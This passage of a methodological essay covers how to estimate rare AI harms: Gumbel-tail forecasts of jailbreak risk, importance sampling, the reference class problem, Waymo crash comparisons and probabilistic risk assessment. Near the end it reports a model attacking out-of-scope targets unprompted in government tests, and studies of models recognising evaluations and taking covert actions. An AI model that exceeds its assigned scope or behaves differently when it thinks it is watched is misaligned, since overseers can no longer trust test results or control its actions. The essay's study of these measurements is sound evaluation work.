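where a is negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of n queries, the highest score should be close to the level that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints log n − b at this step, which does not follow from the line before.

For example, suppose a test shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and that one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts.

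| Number of queries | Approximate elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

In this example, −log p shrinks by a factor of 1.5 each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the factor were 1.4, the last forecast would be about 1 in 29. A small error in the factor has a larger effect the further the developer extrapolates.

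Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability of the riskiest query the *worst-query risk*. Their *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

When queries have different probabilities of causing harm, the deployment risk can be high even if the worst-query risk is low, because many small chances add up.

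The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer would have required many samples per query.

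Forecasts of the worst-query risk for 90,000 queries, based on tests with 900, came within a factor of ten in 86 per cent of cases. Over a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 queries, the share was 72 per cent. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72 per cent and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

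A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of about a factor of 250. It underestimated the worst-query risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are usually the more dangerous mistake. Forecasts of the aggregate risk, made from 1,000 queries for as many as 500,000, had an average error of about a factor of 20.

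They also ran a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole answers and searching them for a telltale keyword. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, the average error was only about a factor of 1.5. All these models date from 2024, and the results may not carry over to newer ones.

The researchers never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The assistant's developer would need elicitation probabilities for at least 365,000 queries to forecast one year within that range. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, since this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But each step on such a plot means ten times as many queries. The forecasts also have no margins of error.

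### Harmful answers after thousands of attempts

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* addresses how much computation it takes to measure elicitation probabilities. The researchers gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the models' safety training. They first generated one answer per request by always choosing the most probable next piece of text. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each request and used an automatic judge to classify them as harmful or not.

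| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer: 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 per cent | 74.0 per cent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 per cent | 63.9 per cent |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 per cent | 27.1 per cent |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 per cent | 17.9 per cent |

The 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. Even so, a buyer who compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B on one answer per request would have seen no difference.

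Errors by the judge could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model never gave a harmful one. But the same judge flagged at least one of Olmo-3-7B's answers for only 17.9 per cent of requests. Its errors therefore probably do not explain most of the result for Llama-3.1-8B, unless Llama's harmless answers are much easier to mistake for harmful ones than Olmo's.

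Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes too much computation for a large test, so the researchers used *importance sampling*. They altered a model's internal values to create a version that gives harmful answers more often. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered version. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers sampled estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer.

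Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less probable under the original model. The estimate is then 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. If the researchers had instead sampled 500 answers from the original model, they would have had about a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answer.

In their experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial systems. It can also underestimate the probability of harm if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model does. The researchers could check it only against 10,000 ordinary samples, which provide little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000, such as an estimate of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

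They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly raise the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst of the 25 alternatives. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general effect. For 100 of the requests, they sampled 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to the original wording and 100 to the worst alternative. At least one answer was harmful for 11 per cent of the original wordings and 61 per cent of the worst alternatives. A developer who tests one wording of each medical question may therefore learn little about how the assistant handles the question as people actually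 ask it.

Finally, the researchers used 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70 per cent, with good results. They used the measured distribution instead of fitting a Gumbel tail, which avoids an assumption about the tail's shape but gives no information about queries riskier than any in the sample. The test was also fairly easy, because they split the rewordings at random and nearly every request must have had versions in both groups.

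### A law of the tail, or a pattern to explain

Suppose the assistant's developer fits the line, forecasts that dangerous answers will appear within 100,000 queries, and is right. The line can reasonably be treated as a statistical law in Hempel's sense. It covers queries that nobody has typed yet, and anyone who knows the line and the amount of traffic can deduce the worst-query risk. With the measured probabilities of the less risky queries, they can calculate the deployment risk too. The line also meets part of Woodward's demand, because it implies how the risk would change if traffic doubled. If someone asks why the assistant passed a test of 1,000 queries but failed in its first week, the developer can answer that the week's traffic included much riskier queries than the test did.

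Extreme value theory supports this reading. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples settle into one of only three patterns, even when the samples come from very different distributions. A similar tail could therefore appear across many models and harms, whatever the details of the mechanism.

However, the theorem does not determine which of the three patterns applies, how large the sample must be, or what a and b are. The scores have a ceiling under one of the other patterns, and grow faster than the Gumbel line implies under the other. Jones and colleagues support their choice of the Gumbel pattern by suggesting that drawing more queries in search of the worst one resembles adding training steps, which lowers a language model's average error in a regular way. They offer this analogy as intuition and leave testing the other patterns to future work. On this evidence,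 the line is closer to a regularity that can be used for prediction than to an explanation of why that regularity holds.

The method also assumes that rare failures are extreme cases of more common near misses. Littlewood and Strigini warned against this kind of assumption for conventional software, where failures come from specific, unobvious combinations of events and a small change in input can completely change the output. Language models suit the method better in one respect, because the probability of a harmful answer can be measured even when the model gives a safe one. But the test may still not include the dangerous combination.

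Suppose one query in a million retrieves the misprinted page and names a drug by the unfamiliar brand, and that 95 per cent of these queries get an answer with a dangerous dose. For each of the remaining queries, the chance of such an answer is below one in a billion. The harm rate is then about one in a million, as before, but a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing none of the dangerous kind. In that case, the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast would be far too low even if the line fitted those scores perfectly.

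The line also doesn't answer the rate question. The values of a and b summarise the combined effect of the model, its filter and its users at the time of the test, so the developer can't tell from them which of the three to change. After an update, the developer would have to fit the line again. To explain the shape of the tail, someone would have to find out what the riskiest queries have in common, and the ten highest-scoring queries are at least a place to start.

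A forecast can be justified without such an explanation. Within the range that Jones and colleagues checked, their record of correct and incorrect forecasts gives some reason to trust the method for similar models and queries. A developer who extrapolates from 1,000 queries to 365 million has no such record. They need some other reason to believe that the riskiest queries in a year of traffic are only more extreme versions of those in the test.

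## Which cases an estimated rate applies to

A count of harms gives a rate for the cases counted. Applying that rate to next year's traffic, another city or a single query means treating the new cases as members of the same group. But every case belongs to many groups, which usually have different rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the *reference class problem*.

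### From Venn to Hájek

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption, the old name for tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has consumption. The first frequency is a reason for him not to move there and the second is a reason to move, and both are correct. Even together, they don't determine how English people with consumption fare in Madeira. If such people make up a small part of both groups, all of them might benefit, or none.

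Hans Reichenbach named the problem in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). His rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In a case like John Smith's, he thought a logician could only advise collecting more data on people who belong to both groups.

Reichenbach was a frequentist, and many philosophers regarded the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism. In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that every major interpretation of probability meets some form of it. A frequency has to be counted within a class, real or imagined. On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases that are favourable, so it depends on how the possibilities are divided. On the logical interpretation, it measures how strongly evidence supports a statement, so it depends on which evidence is used. A long-run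 propensity belongs to a kind of set-up, and any particular throw of a die is an instance of many kinds.

A subjectivist who requires only that degrees of belief obey the rules of probability doesn't need a reference class, and neither does someone who attributes a propensity to a single unrepeatable event. Hájek calls these views "no-theory theories" because they leave it unclear why anyone should be guided by the resulting numbers. But a subjectivist who also requires beliefs to match known frequencies has to decide which frequency to match.

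A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by calling its risk estimate an expert's degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on Hájek's argument and reaches a similar conclusion about judgements of individual cases. The important question is which objective considerations should constrain a person's degrees of belief, and choosing an interpretation of probability does not answer it.

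### Narrow classes, causes and conditional probabilities

Reichenbach's rule is sensible, and Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity has a similar purpose, but narrower classes contain fewer cases, so their rates are harder to estimate precisely. Suppose the assistant has answered 20,000 queries in Portuguese about children's doses, none of them dangerously. By the rule of three, the upper bound for this class is 150 in a million, although the rate for all queries is one in a million. A parent asking such a question has a precise rate for queries that are mostly unlike theirs, and a bound for similar queries that is too loose to exclude much. If we narrow the class until it contains only the parent's own query, its frequency will be 0 or 1, and we won't know which until the assistant has answered.

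Another answer is to divide cases only by factors that affect the outcome. The day of the week probably doesn't affect a dose, so there is no need for separate statistics for each day. Salmon attempted this with his homogeneous cells, using statistical relevance. *The propensity theory* (2007) instead restates propensities using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, and claims to solve the reference class problem that way. But people have to know the causes before they can divide cases by them, and developers often rely on counts because they don't know the causes. Knowing that a factor matters also isn't enough to know the rate among the cases that have it.

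Hájek's own answer is to treat probability as conditional from the start. Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B by the formula

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

as if P(A and B) and P(B) came first. Hájek thinks conditional probability is the more basic notion. The chance of heads given that someone tosses a fair coin is one half, even if there is no definite probability that anyone will toss it. On this view, "What is the probability that this query ends in harm?" is an incomplete question. There is one probability given that it is a query, another given that it is hostile, and so on, and these don't contradict one another. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one. The parent still has to decide which conditional probability to act on, as Hájek acknowledges.

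Choosing a reference class is easier for people who make many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can then reduce the problem efficiently, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. Suppose two engineers divide the assistant's traffic differently, and for the same 100,000 queries one predicts 100 dangerous answers and the other predicts 10. Counting the dangerous answers will show that at least one engineer is badly wrong, but the result of a single query could not show this.

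### Driverless cars and human drivers

Researchers who study driverless cars can count harms in real use. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and the largest study on its list of peer-reviewed crash comparisons is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96 per cent less frequent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. For all crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death, the reduction was 85 per cent, but the interval ran from 39 to 99 per cent because such crashes are rare.

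Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. They imply three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. Treating the three as a random count gives a reduction of 85 to 99 per cent. For crashes with any reported injury, the totals are about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent with an interval of roughly 79 to 85.

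These intervals account only for random variation in the count. Choosing different roads, crashes or drivers can move the result well outside them, as calculations from Waymo's figures show.

| Comparison | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| Waymo's own: five areas, all crash types, all human drivers | 82 per cent |
| The same without San Francisco | 73 per cent |
| The same without a correction for injury crashes that people don't report | 74 per cent |
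| Front-to-rear crashes only | 48 per cent |
| An imagined group of drivers who crash half as often as average | 64 per cent |

San Francisco strongly affects Waymo's advantage over human drivers because human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The city accounts for 30 per cent of Waymo's miles but 54 per cent of the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. If Waymo left the city, its advantage would shrink even though its cars drove the same way as before.

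The crash types also have very different rates. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. For front-to-rear injury crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up about 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17 per cent of the human ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of driverless crashes at several companies, compares only such shares, which requires no mileage data. Waymo's cars have about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes per mile as human drivers, but someone who saw only the shares might think the cars were unusually prone to them.

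Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare unless both count the same kinds of crash. Until a rule change in 2025, companies that run driverless cars had to report even minor incidents to the federal road safety agency, while human drivers leave many collisions unreported. In 41 per cent of the collisions that Waymo reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) studied Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles and could reach no firm conclusion about crashes with any damage or injury, however minor, because they had no matching human figure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports a reduction relative to human drivers of 55 per cent for police-reported crashes and 80 per cent for crashes with a reported injury.

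Two crash rates are comparable only if both count crashes or both count the vehicles involved. In 2022, about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States involved 10.5 million vehicles. If a fleet's rate were calculated as crashed vehicles per mile and the national rate as crashes per mile, an average fleet would appear to crash 78 per cent more often than the national average.

In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies and judged that a person would probably have told the police about only 22 per cent of them. Waymo's cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless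 miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers. Treating the 64 as a random count gives an interval of about 59 to 75 per cent for the reduction, but that interval doesn't allow for mistakes in judging which crashes people would report.

Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent there. The figures cover different crashes and periods. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes. Both figures can be right, because how much safer a Waymo is in San Francisco depends on which crashes are counted and what they are compared with.

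A careful driver may also object to the comparison with all human drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones. Insurance data partly answer this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles. But nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Under Reichenbach's rule, the careful driver would therefore have to use the average for everyone. That average suits Waymo's stated question of how its cars compare with the driving they replace, but it is less suitable for a sober person deciding whether to drive home or call a taxi.

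Insurers have a standard way to combine a narrow class with a wider one, which they call *credibility*. The estimate is

Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × wider rate, where Z = m / (m + k).

Here m is the local mileage, and k is the mileage at which the local record counts as much as the wider one. In Atlanta, Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles with 0.81 injury crashes per million, against 0.67 overall. If an insurer sets k at 20 million miles, Z is 0.30 and the estimate for Atlanta is 0.71. The method helps only where there is a local record. Waymo's cities have hardly any snow and its comparison excludes freeways, so for a snowy freeway Z is zero and the formula returns a rate from dry city streets. Waymo also pools many versions of its software, so it is likewise unclear whether the rate applies to next month's version.

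### A test with the safeguards off

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an attack on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The runs were simulated, and the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous hacking activity.

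The result refutes any claim that Astra would never do such a thing unasked, since one clear case is enough. It is also good evidence that Astra is more prone to do it than Sol, provided both models faced the same tasks under the same conditions. The ratio was 4.6 here but could be quite different for other tasks. If the runs repeated a handful of scenarios, more runs would give a more precise figure for those scenarios but little information about new ones.

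The result does not mean that 29.2 per cent of public sessions with Astra end in an attack. A rough calculation of the public rate would multiply the share of sessions that give the model a comparable task and opportunity, the probability of an attack in such a session, and the probability that the classifiers fail to stop it. Suppose one session in 100,000 resembles the test and the classifiers miss one attack in ten. The rate would then be

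0.00001 × 0.292 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0000003,

or about three in ten million. The institute's test supplies only the 0.292, and I've made up the other two numbers.

 They are there only to show how much the answer depends on facts about users and safeguards.

The true figure could be higher or lower, because OpenAI may have changed the model between the test and the release, and real users may give it longer tasks and more tools than the testers did. The 29.2 per cent figure is more relevant to an organisation that runs the model on security work with the classifiers off, because its sessions resemble the test much more closely than the public's do.

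### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A language model may respond to signs that a situation is artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score was the chance that a model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real exchange, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

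A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and OpenAI o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in their tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common, so the researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the fall. Both studies used models from 2025, and their figures may not apply to newer ones.

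Suppose a model recognises a share r of its test runs, with a harm rate of a in those runs and b in the rest. The test will show an average rate of

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

If 1,000 runs produce ten harms, the overall rate is 1 per cent. If the model recognised 900 of those runs as tests and caused no harm in them, all ten harms came from the other 100, and b, the rate in unrecognised runs, is 10 per cent. If none of the 1,000 runs produces a harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent for the overall rate and 3 per cent for the rate in the 100 unrecognised runs. The 3 per cent bound is the better guide to public use if users' requests rarely look like tests.

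But testers can't simply discard the runs in which the model recognised the test. A model may recognise a test without writing this down, and the runs it doesn't recognise may be unusual in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Recognition can also make the measured rate too high, since a model that takes a target for a simulation may attack it because nobody could get hurt. So Astra's 29.2 per cent is not necessarily an underestimate. Experiments that vary the signs of a test while keeping the task the same can show whether recognition raises or lowers the rate. A sample of real use avoids the problem, but is only available after release.

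### What to publish with a rate

To apply a rate to a new case, readers must be able to check whether the case belongs to the group used to estimate the rate. For this they need to know the harm, the users and the version of the system, which every risk estimate should specify. They also need to know the unit in the denominator, the safeguards in force, the conditions of use, the dates, and how the researchers chose and judged the cases. Readers also need the number of harms and the number of trials so they can calculate an interval for the rate. If the rate comes from a test, they also need to know how often the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

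Separate rates for the groups that matter are even more useful, because readers can then adjust the total to their own circumstances. Suppose a hospital wants to use the assistant and expects only one query in 1,000 to be hostile, compared with one in 100 among the public. With the earlier rates for hostile and ordinary queries, it would calculate

0.001 × 0.0000901 + 0.999 × 0.0000001 ≈ 0.00000019,

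about a fifth of the public rate. But this assumes that the hospital's ordinary queries resemble the public's. If one public query in 100 concerns a dose and half of the hospital's do, ordinary queries there could be 50 times as dangerous. The hospital's rate would then be about five in a million, five times the public rate instead of a fifth of it. The hospital can discover this before it buys the assistant only if the developer publishes the rate for queries about doses.

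## Risk numbers built from models of how harm happens and from expert judgement

Researchers cannot estimate a harm's probability by counting past cases if the harm has hardly ever happened or depends on an unreleased system. Suppose a developer wants to know how much its next model would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks. Such attacks are common, but none has used this model. The developer can still divide an attack into steps, estimate the probability of each step from the available evidence, and calculate the probability of the whole attack. This method is called *probabilistic risk assessment*. Engineers use it for spacecraft and nuclear reactors because their worst failures are also too rare to count.

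Some of the estimates may be little more than informed guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the dangers of AI with the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, argues that risk managers have to use such estimates when they cannot postpone a decision, because doing nothing is also a decision. The engineers who feared for Challenger also had no large statistical trials to rely on.

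Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a company predicts that AI will increase losses from cyberattacks "significantly", almost any later figure will fit. If it predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, reviewers know that the model is probably wrong and can look for the faulty step. Paté-Cornell (2025) adds in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that people who describe risks only in words tend to overlook failures that occur together. One of her examples is three storms that met off the coast of Maine and did far more damage than they would have one after another.

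### Fault trees, event trees and experts

A *fault tree* starts with the harm and works backwards to the combinations of events that could produce it. Suppose criminals have two ways into a company's network. They can trick an employee with a false email, which works in 37.5 per cent of attacks, or exploit a flaw in the company's software, which works in 20 per cent. Either is enough, so engineers join the two with an OR gate. If the two are independent and the criminals try both, the probability that they get in is

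1 − (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.50.

Once inside, they have to install their program before anyone notices, which they manage in 10 per cent of cases. An attack needs both entry and installation, so an AND gate joins them, and the probability of success is 0.50 × 0.10, or 5 per cent.

Now suppose an AI model writes more convincing emails, which work in 75 per cent of attacks. The probability of entry rises to 80 per cent and the probability of success to 8 per cent. The emails work twice as often, but attacks succeed only 1.6 times as often, because some criminals would have got in through the software anyway. A model that didn't help with emails but raised the probability of the last step from 10 to 16 per cent would also bring the total to 8 per cent. A company that knew only the total could not choose between screening its email, which is the response to the first model, and watching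 its network more closely, which is the response to the second.

An *event tree* starts with one event and traces what might follow it. For example, attackers might target 100 companies and install the program at five. If three of those five can restore their files from backups, the other two must pay or lose their data.

As with the assistant's model and filter, a common cause can make the result wrong. If badly run companies neglect both their software and their staff training, every company with the software flaw might also have fallen for the email. The second way in would then add nothing, and the probability of entry would be 37.5 per cent instead of 50.

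When nobody has data for a step, analysts use *expert elicitation*, a set procedure for asking specialists to estimate probabilities and quantities. Paté-Cornell describes expert opinions as both essential and controversial. Experts may have biases, and some may be unaware of gaps in their knowledge, so she advises analysts to consult them mainly about parts of the problem they have real experience with.

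A fault tree has the same form as Hempel's deductive-statistical explanations, since it derives the rate for the whole attack from the rates for its parts. It explains the 5 per cent only if the rates for the parts are correct, so until someone checks them, the tree is only a possible answer to the rate question.

### From a scenario to a distribution

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) begin with a systematic search for hazards. Assessors ask what harm could result from each of a model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and the tools and access people give it. They then trace the pathways from these features to effects on society and record the evidence and assumptions behind every judgement. The results go into a report card of estimated risk levels.

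Reactor engineers can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues do not think that anyone can divide a neural network into parts in this way, and developers keep changing the networks. For new or rare harms they therefore ask assessors to choose broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact probabilities. As Murray and colleagues summarise the method, the likelihood of a harmful scenario is

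P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Suppose assessors put the first probability between 0.1 and 1, and each of the other two between 0.01 and 0.1. The product could then be anything from one in 100,000 to one in 100, which is a factor of 1,000, even though each input varies only by a factor of ten. An assessor who reported only a middle value of about one in 3,000 would hide how wide that range is.

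Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, ask for more detail. They have tested their six-step procedure mainly on cyberattacks. First, they choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their example lists allow 560 combinations, so they discard implausible ones and keep those that are common or that AI seems likely to affect most. Second, they describe each scenario by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt does.

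The third step is to estimate these quantities, mostly from past incidents, for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Specialists review the estimates. To test this review, the researchers sent one expert twelve probabilities after altering three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. Specialists may still miss errors that they share with the researchers.

In the fourth step, the researchers choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and rank its tasks by difficulty. In the fifth, they ask experts to imagine a model that reliably solves tasks up to a certain difficulty but fails at most harder ones, and to estimate each quantity for attackers who can use that model. After repeating this for about five difficulty levels, they can draw a curve relating a model's test score to its effect on the risk. The curve's accuracy is limited by how well the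 experts understand the relationship between test tasks and real attacks.

The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers, then answer again, and the researchers combine the second set. For each question, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. One complete risk model can take up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as experts. The language models' estimates closely tracked those of one of two human groups. They were also similar when the researchers switched between two related benchmarks, though consistent estimates can still be wrong.

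In the sixth step, a computer draws a value for each quantity from the ranges the experts gave, calculates the resulting risk, and repeats this many times. This is a *Monte Carlo simulation*, and the results form a distribution of possible risks. Each round uses a single expert's answers, which avoids mixing one person's assumptions about attackers with another's assumptions about defences.

### Twenty attacks a year

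Suppose criminals make 20 attempts a year in the ransomware scenario. Without AI help, 5 per cent succeed. With the new model, the experts' best guess is 8 per cent, and their plausible range is 6 to 15 per cent.

| Probability that an attempt succeeds | Average successes per year | Extra successes because of AI | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent (no AI help) | 1.0 | none | 64 per cent |
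| 6 per cent (lowest plausible value) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 71 per cent |
| 8 per cent (best guess) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 81 per cent |
| 15 per cent (highest plausible value) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 96 per cent |

The highest estimate of the success rate is two and a half times the lowest, but the highest estimate of the extra harm is ten times the lowest, because the calculation subtracts the one success a year that would have occurred anyway. A developer who reports "0.6 extra successes a year" without the range leaves out most of what the experts said.

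The range describes uncertainty about the average, but the number of successful attacks would vary from year to year even if the average were known. At a success rate of exactly 8 per cent, about 19 years in 100 would pass without a successful attack, compared with about 36 at 5 per cent. One year without a successful attack would therefore be weak evidence that the model had made no difference. Over ten years, the average totals would be 10 without the model and 16 with it, so a total of 13 would not be surprising in either case. A predicted tenfold increase would be much easier to check.

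Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they treat some related quantities as independent. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, criminals make 10 attempts and 5 per cent succeed. In the other, attacks have become easy and profitable, so they make 30 attempts and 11 per cent succeed. Multiplying the average number of attempts (20) by the average success rate (8 per cent) gives 1.6 successes. But the two futures produce 0.5 and 3.3 successes, so the true average is 1.9.

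Rare, very costly attacks cause a larger error. If 99 successful attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an expert thinking of a typical attack will say $1 million. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the total in such cases, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. They also make no allowance for attack methods missing from the tree.

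### The reactor study of 1975

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission began WASH-1400, a study of reactor accidents. Its analysts used fault trees and event trees to estimate how often accidents would happen and what harm they would do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had since taken over as regulator, announced the final report in October 1975. In its press release, quoted in a later policy statement (NRC, 1979), the NRC put the chance that a person living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. It also claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities.

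After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, the regulator asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that it greatly understated their margins of error. The analysts had often had too little data and could not quantify failures with a common cause. The group also found the study so unclear that outside reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning. They thought its Executive Summary described it poorly and could give readers a more favourable impression of reactors than the study justified.

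In January 1979, the NRC accepted these findings. It withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. But it still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. It allowed its staff to use the method to compare accident sequences or designs, but not to estimate how often a particular part of a plant would fail unless they had adequate data.

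Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. WASH-1400 had found that apparently minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. Its trees were therefore informative about how accidents happen, although its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

The ransomware example has the same two kinds of result. The claim that better emails make attacks 1.6 times as likely to succeed doesn't depend on how many attempts criminals make, but the claim that they cause 0.6 extra successes a year does, and that figure would be six if there were 200 attempts. Wisakanto and colleagues want absolute estimates that people can compare across different risks. The NRC was unwilling to accept such estimates for reactors based on the data available in the 1970s.

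The reviewers could separate the useful parts of WASH-1400 from the unreliable ones because the analysts had published their steps, even if they had explained them badly. Someone who read only the press release could not check the figure of one in five billion in this way.

### Feynman and the Space Shuttle

Managers at NASA published even less support for their estimate of the Shuttle's reliability. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official Challenger accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. A chance of 1 in 100,000 would mean that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

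Engineers at the manufacturer estimated a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the main engines alone, while NASA's engineers estimated 1 in 300 and their managers 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, and nobody could tell from the four numbers who was right.

Feynman made his own rough estimate in steps a reader can follow. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, which gives a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Someone who expected three surprises could repeat the calculation and get about 1 in 170.

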